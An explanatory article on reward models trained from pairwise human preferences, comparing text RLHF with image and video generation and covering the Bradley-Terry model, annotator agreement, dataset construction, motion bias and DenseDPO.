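# Reward models trained on pairwise human preferences: video and other generated media compared with text

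## Reward models and pairwise comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a numerical score to an output of a generative system, such as an answer, a picture or a video clip, to estimate how good people would find it. Developers train it on pairwise comparisons, in which a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt (the user's written request) and picks the better one or, in some projects, declares a tie. After enough comparisons, the model can score outputs that nobody has looked at, and developers use these scores to train the generative system. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is best known from text assistants, but developers of image and video generators have since adopted it with most of the arithmetic unchanged. The judging is different, because a viewer has to weigh how a clip looks, how it moves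 and whether it matches the prompt.

### Why nobody writes the score by hand

No rule determines whether a summary is good in the way that the rules of chess determine who won. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. A designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Any simple function only approximates what the designer wants, and a robot that maximises the approximation often does something the designer did not want.

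For text, researchers long relied on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, called it a rough proxy for quality. They found that people preferred summaries optimised for a reward model's score to those optimised for ROUGE. Training a model only to imitate human writing has a different weakness, because the training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between two synonyms.

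Image researchers had a formula too, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how closely a batch of generated images resembles a batch of real ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, ranked six image generators by eye and found a rank correlation of 0.09 between their ranking and FID's, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The human ranking and the FID scores came from different prompts, though, which may account for part of the gap. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, used photo captions from one standard collection for both, with nine generators, and the correlation came out at −0.900. The generators with the better FID were mostly the ones people liked less. (FID takes no account of the prompt at all.)

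A formula for video would also need a weight for movement. In *SafeSora*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) had crowdworkers compare clips on four qualities, including informativeness, which is roughly how much happens in the clip. Informativeness correlated only weakly with the other three qualities, and sometimes negatively. The researchers guessed that generators of the time made more mistakes when more was happening. A designer would therefore have to decide how many more mistakes to accept in a livelier clip before adding up the four qualities.

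### Choosing instead of scoring

People can recognise a good clip even if they cannot define one, and there are two obvious ways to collect their judgements. In a pointwise rating, the annotator (the person labelling the outputs) scores one output on its own, for example from 1 to 5. In a pairwise comparison, the annotator only says which of two outputs is better. Ratings depend on each annotator's private scale, so two annotators may give different scores to outputs they consider equally good, and the same annotator may be stricter at some times than at others. Comparisons don't need this scale because the annotator judges the two outputs against each other.

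Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They also ran a test in which a program replaced people and supplied either perfect comparisons or perfect scores. Comparisons worked much better for simulated robots, where the size of the rewards varied a lot, but neither method was consistently better in Atari games. These results suggest that comparisons can be easier to learn from even when the scores contain no error, though the test did not measure human consistency.

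The most direct evidence for video comes from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The same professional annotators rated individual videos from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. The researchers then trained one reward model on the ratings and another on the comparisons, using increasing shares of the data. Both models improved with more data, and the one trained on comparisons performed better at each size. Annotators could often say which of two videos was better even when they had given both the same rating. The test probably favours the comparison model somewhat, since it also consists of pairs.

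Some reward models still use ratings. *VideoScore* (2024), for example, is trained on human scores for 37,600 generated videos. Ratings can also record how good each clip is, whereas an annotator who only picks the better of two terrible clips has no way to record that both are terrible.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, nearly everyone uses an assumption that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied in the 1920s. Give output A the score rA and output B the score rB. The Bradley-Terry model then sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at

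P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A scores 3 and B scores 2. The gap is 1, so the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Each extra point of gap multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7. Elo ratings in chess use the same curve in different units, and a gap of 1 here corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Training a reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

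Only the gap appears in the formula, so only differences between scores have meaning. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same 73% as scores of 3 and 2, and a score of 2.3 on its own is neither good nor bad. Developers who want a fixed zero have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, did the same with answers written by their annotators. Both outputs in a comparison share a prompt, so the comparisons also do not determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another. A reward model could add 5 points to every answer about cooking without changing any of its predictions about which answer people would choose.

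Comparisons also leave the rewards within a clip underdetermined. Christiano and colleagues computed a clip's score by adding up a reward for each moment in it, but people compared only whole clips, so the labels did not record which moments decided a preference. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still fits the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of behaviour clips, states that comparisons constrain the order of whole clips but do not uniquely determine the reward at each step.

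Scoring every output on a single scale is a strong but useful assumption. If A scores 1 point higher than B and B scores 1 point higher than C, then A must score 2 points higher than C, and the model predicts an 88% preference for A over C even if nobody has compared them. But the assumption also rules out cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Cycles can arise from a simple rule, such as always choosing the clip that wins on two out of three qualities, say look, movement and match with the prompt. If A ranks first, second and third on those qualities, B second, third and first, and C third, first and second, then a viewer who follows this rule prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

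The formula also implies near-certainty when the gap is large, but people sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so the predicted preference never exceeds 95%.

### Measuring how far annotators agree

If preference is probabilistic, two careful annotators will sometimes disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. For a pair with a score gap of 1, two annotators who choose independently both pick A with probability 0.73 × 0.73 and both pick B with probability 0.27 × 0.27, so they agree only 61% of the time. Low agreement can therefore come from careless annotators or from pairs with close scores.

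Raw agreement also includes luck. Kappa corrects for that:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 80. If each picks the left-hand clip half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. If each instead picks the left-hand clip 90% of the time, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the same 80 matches give a kappa of about −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

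The number of options matters as well. With "tie" as a third label, and all three labels equally common, chance agreement drops to a third and 80 matches give a kappa of 0.70. Raw figures from a project with ties and one without are not comparable as they stand. For scale, the annotators who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed about 73% of the time, which would be a kappa of about 0.45 if they had two equally common labels. (Cohen's kappa is the version for two annotators; Fleiss's kappa handles more.)

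### How text and video generators work

A text generator writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one and adds it to the text. Multiplying the probabilities of the selected tokens gives the probability of the entire answer, which several training methods require. The reward model usually scores only the finished text. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, gave one reward to each completed summary.

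Most video generators use diffusion, which creates a clip by removing noise from the whole clip in steps. *InstructVideo* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the process for ModelScopeT2V, which makes clips of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels. To train the generator, developers compress a real clip, mix in a known amount of random noise and have a network estimate that noise, given the clip's caption. To make a new clip, the generator starts with pure noise for all 16 frames. The network estimates the noise, the generator removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, typically for 20 or 50 steps. A final stage turns the compressed result back into pixels.

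The early steps fix the coarse structure and the later ones fill in detail. Xu and colleagues observed this in images by using a reward model to score the generator's running guess at the finished picture over 40 steps. Every picture scored badly up to step 15, and the reward model could reliably tell good pictures from bad only after about step 30. Many recent video generators use rectified flow, a variant that follows the same outline. Liu and colleagues explain that its network estimates the direction of a straight path between the noise and the finished clip.

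When a text answer is half generated, its first half can already be read, whereas a half-finished video is a blurred version of the whole clip. Denoising also does not yield a probability for the finished output as text generation does, so methods from text need adapting.

Researchers usually build a reward model from a general-purpose model. For text, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed the last layer, which produces the next token, and had the model output a single number instead. For video, researchers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes images or video frames together with text and can, for instance, answer questions about them. The reward model needs both the clip and the prompt because the score depends on whether they match. Liu and colleagues used a small vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-2B.

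### From simulated robots to generated video

Researchers had been training software agents from human ratings and rankings since at least 2011, mostly on small problems. Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up in 2017 using video. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The robot tasks needed about 700 comparisons each and the games 5,500. The researchers made 900 comparisons in under an hour to teach a one-legged robot to do a backflip, a movement nobody had a formula for scoring.

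They also tried single frames, but would have needed many more comparisons to get the same result. The method only partly resembles today's video work, because people judged the robots' behaviour by watching video clips, while the reward model for the robots took the simulator's observations and the robot's actions as input.

By 2019 researchers had applied the method to language models. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred summaries from a model trained with these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended the method to prompts that customers submitted to OpenAI's models. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and ranking nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Annotators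 preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Image preference datasets appeared in the spring of 2023. Xu and colleagues closely followed the method used for text, including the rankings of four to nine outputs, and obtained 136,892 pairs from trained annotators. Kirstain and colleagues built a free web application where people generated images for their own purposes and chose between two at a time, with ties allowed. They collected more than 500,000 choices, each made by the person who wrote the prompt. *FestDPO* (2026) still uses the second version of this dataset, which has 851,293 pairs.

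At the end of 2023, there was no reward model made for video generators. Yuan and colleagues considered a large set of human video comparisons prohibitively expensive, so they used a reward model that others had trained on 430,000 pairs of still images. Scoring many closely spaced frames made the motion less continuous, so they scored only four frames per clip, one from each quarter. Averaging the four scores equally still produced twitching shapes and flickering colours, until they gave the middle of the clip more weight. An image reward model scores one frame at a time, so it doesn't directly reward smooth movement between frames.

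In June 2024 Dai and colleagues released what they believed to be the first dataset of human preferences for text-to-video generation, with 51,691 comparisons. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model to it, as others had done for text. At the end of that year, *VisionReward* (2024) still listed the lack of effective reward models for video as one of the field's two main problems.

One problem was that the data quickly became outdated. Liu and colleagues argued that people had judged short, low-resolution clips from early generators, and that a reward model trained on those judgements would penalize glitches that newer generators no longer produced and would miss fine detail. They collected 182,000 new comparisons of videos from 12 generators, six of which were released between March and December 2024. The clips are three to six seconds long.

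## Choosing which outputs to compare

Developers choose which two outputs annotators compare, and this choice limits what a reward model can learn. If both answers to every prompt are equally polite, the comparisons do not show how much people value politeness. If two outputs differ in ten ways at once, the annotator's choice does not show which of the ten mattered. Pairs of text answers are often too alike, while pairs of video clips often differ too much.

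### Sampling text answers

A text generator usually selects its tokens at random, so the same prompt can give a different answer each time. One of the simplest ways to get two outputs to compare is therefore to sample the same model twice. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) did this for 4,000 prompts, with one answer at a temperature of 0.6 and the other at 0.9. Temperature controls how often the generator selects less probable tokens, and using two different values was meant to make the answers less alike. An AI model judged the pairs, but the same sampling works with human annotators.

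Other developers compare outputs from several models. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took the prompts for *HelpSteer3-Preference* from two public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one. They used 17 language models that were popular in August 2024, from Gemma with 2 billion parameters to larger ones such as Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. In longer conversations, they also replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with new ones from these models, and people judged only the last reply. The dataset has 40,476 pairs covering general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English.

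Text preference data also becomes outdated. Wang and colleagues consider the first general-purpose preference datasets, from 2022 and 2023, low quality, partly because the answers came from a few models that were weak by the standards of May 2025. But new text answers take little compute to generate, so developers can keep the prompts, have the current model answer them again and send the new pairs to annotators.

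However, adding more models does not guarantee more variety. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers to everyday prompts, which the researchers had prepared to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. People's choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the human preferences. If a grieving user would like an answer that draws on their faith, but none of the sampled answers mentions faith, comparing those answers cannot reveal this preference.

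Raising the temperature did not reliably make the answers more varied. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers separately from one model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged across models. When they asked a model to write all four answers at once and represent diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. (An AI judge classified the answers and was 80% to 91% accurate on those the researchers had labelled themselves.) Other models also learned people's differing preferences better from these deliberately varied answers, which came from one model, than from answers sampled separately from 21 models. The researchers used the all-at-once method to collect 233,319 comparisons.

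### The VideoReward dataset

Liu and colleagues collected 182,000 video comparisons for their reward model, VideoReward. They gathered prompts from the internet in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles, and used GPT-4o to expand them. After removing repetitive, irrelevant and unsafe prompts, they had 16,000. They used 12 video generators to make 108,000 clips from these prompts, then paired clips that had the same prompt but came from different generators.

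Not every generator received every prompt. On average, each prompt has almost seven clips and about 11 labelled pairs, and each clip appears in three or four pairs. The researchers favoured recent generators when choosing pairs. The six released from March 2024 onwards made about 70% of the clips but fill more than 80% of the places in the pairs. The researchers also set aside 13,000 pairs to check the reward model, all with prompts that never appear in the training data.

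Using a clip in several pairs yields more comparisons for each clip generated. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) pairs every clip with every other clip for the same prompt in a study that checks an automatic benchmark against human preferences. Nine generators each made a clip for 500 prompts, which gave 36 pairs per prompt, or 18,000 pairs from 4,500 clips. These pairs are less varied than 18,000 pairs of separate clips would be, because each clip appears in eight pairs, and one badly distorted clip could decide all eight.

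### Why data from older generators goes stale

If a reward model trained on clips from 2023 learned mainly to detect flicker, it would give two newer, flicker-free clips nearly the same score, even if people clearly preferred one of them.

Liu and colleagues tested several reward models on two sets of human-labelled video pairs. GenAI-Bench has clips of about two seconds, mostly from early generators, and VideoScore agreed with people on 72% of its pairs, excluding ties. The other set, which the researchers labelled themselves, has clips of four to six seconds from 12 newer generators. On these pairs, VideoScore agreed with people 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. VisionReward's training data included videos from some recent generators, and its agreement with people fell only from 72% to 68%.

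VideoReward scored 73% on the older clips and 74% on the newer ones, but these figures are not quite comparable. The older clips looked and moved so differently from its training data that the researchers used only its score for how well a clip matches the prompt. A mismatch in age therefore seems to cause problems whether the training clips are older or newer than the clips being judged. VideoScore's drop to 50% may not be entirely due to the age of its data, since, unlike VideoReward, it learned from ratings of single clips.

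Refreshing the data takes more work for video than for text. Developers have to generate every clip again with newer systems, and annotators have to watch the results.

### Motion bias

Two clips for the same prompt can differ in almost everything, including the setting, the camera angle, the colours, what happens and how fast. Clips from different generators may also differ in length and resolution, and a reward model might learn to recognise the generator instead of judging the clip. Clips from a single generator can still differ in layout and movement, because each starts from its own random noise and the early denoising steps determine both.

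According to *DenseDPO* (Wu, Kag and colleagues, 2025), such pairs often contain one clip that is nearly static but looks clean, and another that has the movement described in the prompt but also has distorted limbs or flicker. Generators make slow clips well and fast ones badly. Annotators tend to choose the clean clip, so the labels favour low motion, even if every annotator would have preferred a lively clip without the faults.

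The effect became visible when the researchers trained a generator on these labelled pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. On 419 prompts describing human action, an automatic measure of the amount of motion fell from 83.7 to 72.6, while the scores for visual quality, smoothness and match with the prompt all rose. The instructions may have contributed to the drop in motion, because they asked annotators to consider the match with the prompt, visual quality and consistency over time, but not the amount of motion. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, told their annotators to mark down still scenes when judging motion.

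People do not seem to like stillness for its own sake. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) made copies of AI-edited videos with less motion by repeating frames, and changed nothing else. Twenty-five people compared the copies with the originals and preferred the originals in 96% of votes when the change was mild and 98% when it was stronger. Repeating frames also makes a clip stutter, which viewers may dislike in itself, so the study does not directly measure how people feel about smooth, slow movement. But the results fit the explanation that annotators who choose static clips are avoiding visible errors.

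Wu and colleagues compare motion bias to the preference for longer answers in text. In both cases, the labels reward a property that is easy to change and that developers did not mean to reward. Training on these labels makes text generators write more than people need, but it makes video generators show less motion than people asked for.

A reward model can learn the bias in its labels. Wu and colleagues made frozen copies of 10,000 generated clips by repeating a single frame from each, then had two reward models score both versions. VisionReward preferred the frozen copy about 70% of the time, and VideoReward only about 20% of the time. The researchers think the difference comes from how the models combine their scores. VisionReward weights its separate judgements to match people's overall choices, which include the motion bias, while VideoReward takes a plain average of its scores for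 visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Separate scores don't fully prevent the bias, though. On edited videos, Li and colleagues found that VideoReward preferred the original to a frozen copy only 43% of the time.

### Matching the two clips

If the trouble is that the clips move differently, one solution is to make them move alike. Wu and colleagues did this by starting both clips from the same real video. They collected about 55,000 captioned videos, filtering them for visual quality and motion, and used GPT-4o to keep those with demanding movement, such as a skateboarder's jump. They then added two different samples of random noise to a video:

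noisy clip = (1 − η) × real clip + η × noise

The number η (eta) is the share of noise in the mixture of real clip and noise. At η = 1 the generator starts from pure noise, as in ordinary generation. At η = 0.75 the mixture is still one quarter real clip, and a generator that normally takes 40 steps skips the first 10 and removes noise in the remaining 30. Because the early steps settle the overall movement, both finished clips largely keep the movement of the real video. They differ in details such as hands, faces and textures, which the generator had to recreate. The researchers chose η at random between 0.65 and 0.8 for each pair.

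Both clips in a pair need the same noise level, η. When the researchers tried different values, the clip with less noise usually won because it kept more of the real video. The generator quickly learned to fit these labels, but its videos did not get better. The researchers suspect it had learned to tell the two noise levels apart.

Matching the clips also lets annotators label them in more detail, because both clips show the same moment of the same action at the same time and can be compared second by second. Wu and colleagues cut their five-second clips into one-second segments and had annotators choose the better segment, or a tie, for each second. In more than 60% of the pairs, each clip won at least one segment. For example, a dancer's arm might bend the wrong way at the start of one clip and at the end of the other. An annotator who has to give the whole pair one label must call it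 a tie or choose the clip with fewer faults, and choosing a clip also rewards its faulty part.

DenseDPO trains the generator on the segment labels and ignores tied segments. The researchers compared it with ordinary DPO trained on 30,000 pairs of independently generated clips, and with DPO trained on 30,000 matched pairs with one label each. For DenseDPO, they labelled the segments of 10,000 of the matched pairs. The table gives their results on 128 prompts with difficult motion, as scored by VisionReward's separate judgements. Higher numbers are better, except for motion, where the aim was to keep the original level.

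| Training | Text alignment | Visual quality | Consistency over time | Amount of motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.770 | 0.192 | 0.354 | 0.680 |
| Ordinary DPO, 30,000 independent pairs | 0.867 | 0.371 | 0.636 | 0.535 |
| DPO, 30,000 matched pairs | 0.843 | 0.341 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| DenseDPO, 10,000 matched pairs with segment labels | 0.863 | 0.376 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

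DenseDPO kept all of the generator's motion and roughly equalled ordinary DPO on everything else. VisionReward favors frozen clips, which makes it a slightly awkward measure for this comparison, but other evidence supports the same conclusion. On the 419 action prompts, ordinary DPO lowered the generator's score on the automatic measure of motion to 72.6, while DenseDPO raised it slightly, to 84.7. People who compared the videos also saw much more motion in DenseDPO's and otherwise rated the two methods about equally.

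DenseDPO needed a third as many labelled pairs, but labelling the segments of its 10,000 pairs took annotators about as long as giving 30,000 independent pairs one label each. The amount of usable data was also similar. About 20,000 of the independent pairs ended in ties, which left around 10,000 for training, while more than 8,000 of DenseDPO's pairs had at least one segment with a winner. DenseDPO therefore mainly reduces the number of clips to generate.

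Segment labels helped because they showed which seconds were better, not because annotators judged short segments more accurately than whole clips. When the researchers replaced each matched pair's segment labels with a single label for the clip that had won more segments, training gave almost the same results as with ordinary whole-clip labels. Shorter segments help only up to a point. In a smaller test with 5,000 pairs, one-second segments worked better than two-second ones, but half-second segments did about as well as one-second ones and cost twice as much to label.

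Wrong labels reduce visual quality more than missing labels do. When the researchers randomly reversed 40% of the winning and losing segment labels, the visual quality score fell from 0.376 to 0.250. Using half as many labels lowered it only to 0.305, and using twice as many raised it to 0.395.

### What matched pairs lose

The two middle methods in the table differ only in how the researchers made the pairs. Both used the same 30,000 prompts and one label per pair, and both produced about 10,000 usable pairs. Matching preserved most of the motion, but it lowered visual quality from 0.371 to 0.341 and text alignment from 0.867 to 0.843. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of variety. When both clips copy the same real video, they rarely differ in composition or in which objects appear, so a generator can learn little about either from the labels.

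They also describe a less obvious problem with DPO. Roughly, DPO trains a generator to get better at removing noise from the winning clip and worse at removing it from the losing clip. In matched clips, much of the picture is nearly identical and looks like the real video. The two effects don't cancel out there, because the generator makes larger errors on the losing clip, even in the parts without faults, and larger errors have a stronger effect on training. As a result, the generator gets worse at producing parts of the picture that were fine.

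To check the claim about errors, the researchers blurred the central sixteenth of 5,195 real images and added the same noise to the blurred and original versions. They then measured the errors that Flux-dev, an image generator, made outside the blurred area. These errors were larger for the blurred version and grew as the blur got stronger. This supports the explanation, but the test used still images and involved no training, so it doesn't show how much the effect harms a video generator. Segment labels reduce the problem because tied segments no longer affect training. Labeling every pixel would be ideal, but annotators couldn't do it in practice.

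Matched pairs also provide little information about which motion people prefer. If both clips show the same jump at the same speed, choosing between them can't show whether people would prefer a higher or faster one. This is acceptable when developers only want to preserve a generator's existing motion, but a reward model trained only on such pairs would have almost no basis for scoring a lively clip against a slow one.

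Wu and colleagues suggest a compromise where the generator makes both clips from the same starting image. The clips would share a setting and a subject but could develop differently, which would restore some variety. The amount of motion could also differ again, so some of the bias might return.

### Pairing generators that accept the same commands

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of partial matching for video generators that let a user steer the camera. Such a generator takes a picture, a caption and a series of camera commands, such as moving forward or turning left, and produces a video of the scene from the moving camera. Both clips in a pair share the picture, caption and camera path. The better clip should follow the commands and look good.

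Some generators accept only certain commands. If only one of two generators can tilt the camera, it wins easily on a path with a tilt, and the label shows only that the other lacks the feature. The researchers therefore pair two generators only on paths that both support. Of their eight generators, those in the Matrix-Game family support only some kinds of path, so they appear in fewer pairs. The researchers balance how often each combination of generators with full camera control occurs, so that the labels depend less on which generators are paired.

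They made 50,000 pairs in this way, using 224 camera paths of 11 commands each. An AI model labelled short sections of these clips, and a second model and people checked them further. The clips in a pair can still differ in resolution and shape, because the researchers kept each generator's default resolution so that the reward model would train on different formats.

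## What annotators are asked and how far they agree

After choosing a pair of outputs, developers decide what to ask annotators about it. An annotator can pick the better output overall, pick the better one on each of several qualities, or declare a tie. Developers can also have annotators rate each output separately, either from 1 to 5 or as pass or fail. The form of the question affects how often two annotators agree, though less than it appears from the raw figures.

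### One question or several

Text projects usually ask annotators for one overall judgement. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked whole answers, so each ranking combined accuracy, usefulness and style. Video projects more often ask separate questions, usually about visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. A clip can look sharp and match the prompt while its characters move unnaturally. If annotators only say which clip is better overall, researchers can't tell which of these qualities decided the choice.

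Video researchers have not settled on a standard set of questions. *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 89 papers on video generation since 2016. Of these, 44 used only automatic measures. Among the rest, nearly 70% had people compare videos, and 17 papers used ratings on three-point or five-point scales. Ten papers asked for an overall preference, while others asked about as many as 16 separate qualities. These papers mostly used the answers to rank generators, but annotators face the same questions when developers train a reward model on the answers. Only two of the papers measured agreement between annotators.

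Studies also differ in whether they allow ties. Without a tie option, annotators have to guess when two clips seem equally good. With one, each annotator has to decide how small a difference counts as a tie, and *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this threshold is hard to standardise. *UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divides ties into "same good" and "same bad", so that two excellent clips get a different label from two terrible ones.

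### Combining the answers

For VideoReward, Liu and colleagues had three annotators independently compare each pair of clips on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. For each dimension, the annotators chose clip A, clip B or a tie. The guidelines kept the dimensions separate. Visual quality covered what a viewer could judge without any movement, such as sharpness, detail and whether the picture makes sense. Motion quality covered stability, natural movement and the amount of motion, and text alignment covered the subject, action, setting, style and camera movement. When the annotators disagreed, another reviewer looked at the pair and set the final label.

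This procedure gives every question a single answer but hides how much the annotators disagreed. If the reviewer sides with two annotators against the third, the pair gets the same label as one on which all three agreed. Liu and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer had to intervene.

Developers who want to train a reward model with a single score also have to combine the separate answers into one label. For *Through the PRISM*, by Wu, Po and colleagues (2026), three professional annotators compared each pair of clips on visual quality, text alignment and motion quality, and the researchers dropped every pair whose dimensions conflicted. If clip A won on visual quality and tied on the other two dimensions, they kept the pair as a win for A. If A won on visual quality but B won on motion quality, they discarded the pair. They kept pairs that tied on all three dimensions as ties.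 This left 26,391 pairs for training and 1,440 for testing.

The rule produces labels that few people would dispute, but it discards the pairs that show how people weigh one quality against another. For example, it would probably discard a pair in which one clip is clean but nearly static and the other is lively but has distorted hands. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs therefore has little data on how much distortion people will accept for more movement.

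Dai and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two clips was more helpful and, separately, which was less harmful, as some earlier text projects had done. Before choosing the more helpful clip, workers compared the two on four narrower qualities. Before choosing the less harmful one, they marked which of 12 kinds of harm, such as violence or animal abuse, each clip contained. The researchers discarded answers that contradicted these marks, such as calling a clip marked for harm safer than one with no marks. They did not tell workers how to weigh the four qualities, and workers' overall helpfulness choices mostly followed how well the clip matched the prompt, with a correlation of 0.85.

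For prompts that might lead to harmful videos, 53% of the helpfulness choices contradicted the harmlessness choices. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence that the two goals conflict, but two unrelated either-or choices would contradict each other half the time. The 53% figure therefore mainly suggests that the more helpful clip is about as likely as not to be the safer one. A single overall label for a pair of these clips would not show whether the annotator put helpfulness or safety first.

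If a video has sound, annotators also have to judge the sound itself, whether it fits the picture, and whether it comes at the right moment. Footsteps heard half a second late are a fault even if the picture and the recording are both flawless.

### Pass or fail

Lian and colleagues think pairwise comparison is the wrong task for many clips. When two clips are about equally good, annotators have to guess, which adds noise to the labels. Annotators who rate clips have a similar problem when choosing between, say, a 3 and a 4. Lian and colleagues point out that the annotators who rated clips for VideoScore reached a kappa below 0.1 in one trial, while those who answered yes-or-no questions for VisionReward agreed about 89% of the time.

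They therefore showed annotators one video at a time and asked only whether it passed or failed on a given dimension. The dimensions were physical plausibility, match with the prompt, and deformity, such as malformed faces and limbs or bodies that melt and flicker. To test the method, they had five annotators label part of the data both this way and by comparing pairs. Raw agreement was 77.3% (kappa 0.49) on the pass-or-fail question and 54.7% (kappa 0.35) on the pairs.

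The difference in raw agreement, almost 23 percentage points, looks dramatic, but much of it comes from the number of possible answers. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the level of agreement that chance alone would produce:

chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For pass or fail judgments, chance agreement is (0.773 − 0.493)/(1 − 0.493), or about 55%, as expected with two options when one is about twice as common as the other. For comparisons, it is (0.547 − 0.349)/(1 − 0.349), or about 30%. With three options, chance agreement would be at least 33%, so the comparison task probably offered at least four, perhaps with two kinds of tie as in *UVE*.

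If the comparison task had kept its kappa of 0.35 but had the pass-or-fail task's chance level of 55%, its raw agreement would have been about 71%, which closes 16 of the 23 points between the two tasks. If the pass-or-fail task had instead had a chance level of 30%, its raw agreement would have been about 65%, which closes 13 points. The answer options therefore account for between a half and three quarters of the gap. The rest is a real difference in consistency, and the pass-or-fail task still has a clear advantage, with a kappa of 0.49 against 0.35.

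Part of that advantage arises because annotators don't have to say which of two passing clips is better, and those may be the pairs they would have disagreed on.

### Making pairs from passes and fails

The Bradley-Terry model needs pairs, so Lian and colleagues construct them from pass-or-fail labels by assuming that every clip that passed is better than every clip that failed. The two clips don't need to share a prompt, so a passing clip of a dog can be ranked above a failing clip of a city street. To judge how well clips match their prompts, the reward model is given each clip with its own prompt.

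This yields many pairs from few labels. For example, 60 passes and 40 fails give 2,400 possible pairs of a pass and a fail. The researchers had labels for 250,000 training clips and drew 350,000 such pairs at random. They added 150,000 pairs of two passes, which they treated as ties. They did not treat two fails as a tie, because one failed clip may be much worse than another. Two passes can also differ, so they recommend treating them as a tie only for dimensions where a pass means that any remaining difference is negligible.

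Pairing clips across prompts made little difference to the reward model's accuracy. On clips from generators outside the training data, the version trained on pairs from different prompts got 79.5% right for physics and deformity, compared with 79.2% for the version trained on pairs from the same prompt. For match with the prompt, the figures were 60.3% and 59.3%. Pairing across prompts also lets developers use prompts for which they have only one clip.

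These pairs also have a theoretical advantage because they link the scores for different prompts, which comparisons within a prompt cannot do. But pairing across prompts may introduce a bias, since some subjects are harder to generate. If most gymnastics clips fail, a reward model could fit many of the pairs just by giving gymnastics lower scores. That shortcut doesn't help when both clips in a pair show gymnastics.

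### When comparisons are more consistent

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reached nearly the opposite result with still images. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts assigned to each of three categories (landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds). They rated each painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including composition and brush technique. The same experts also compared pairs of these paintings on those qualities, with ties allowed. This gave 3,750 ratings and 45,900 comparisons.

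The researchers turned each expert's answers into a ranking of the 50 paintings in a category and measured how similar the experts' rankings were. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. Unlike kappa, W is not corrected for chance, and five random rankings would have an average W of 0.2. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was roughly 0.74 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings.

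Both results can hold because the studies tested comparisons against different alternatives. An expert who rates a painting's composition has to divide a vague quality into five levels, and another expert may divide it differently. An annotator who checks a clip for a third arm makes only one distinction, which written criteria define. Together, the studies suggest that pass-or-fail judgments are more consistent than comparisons, and comparisons more consistent than ratings on a longer scale, at least when the pass-or-fail question concerns a visible fault.

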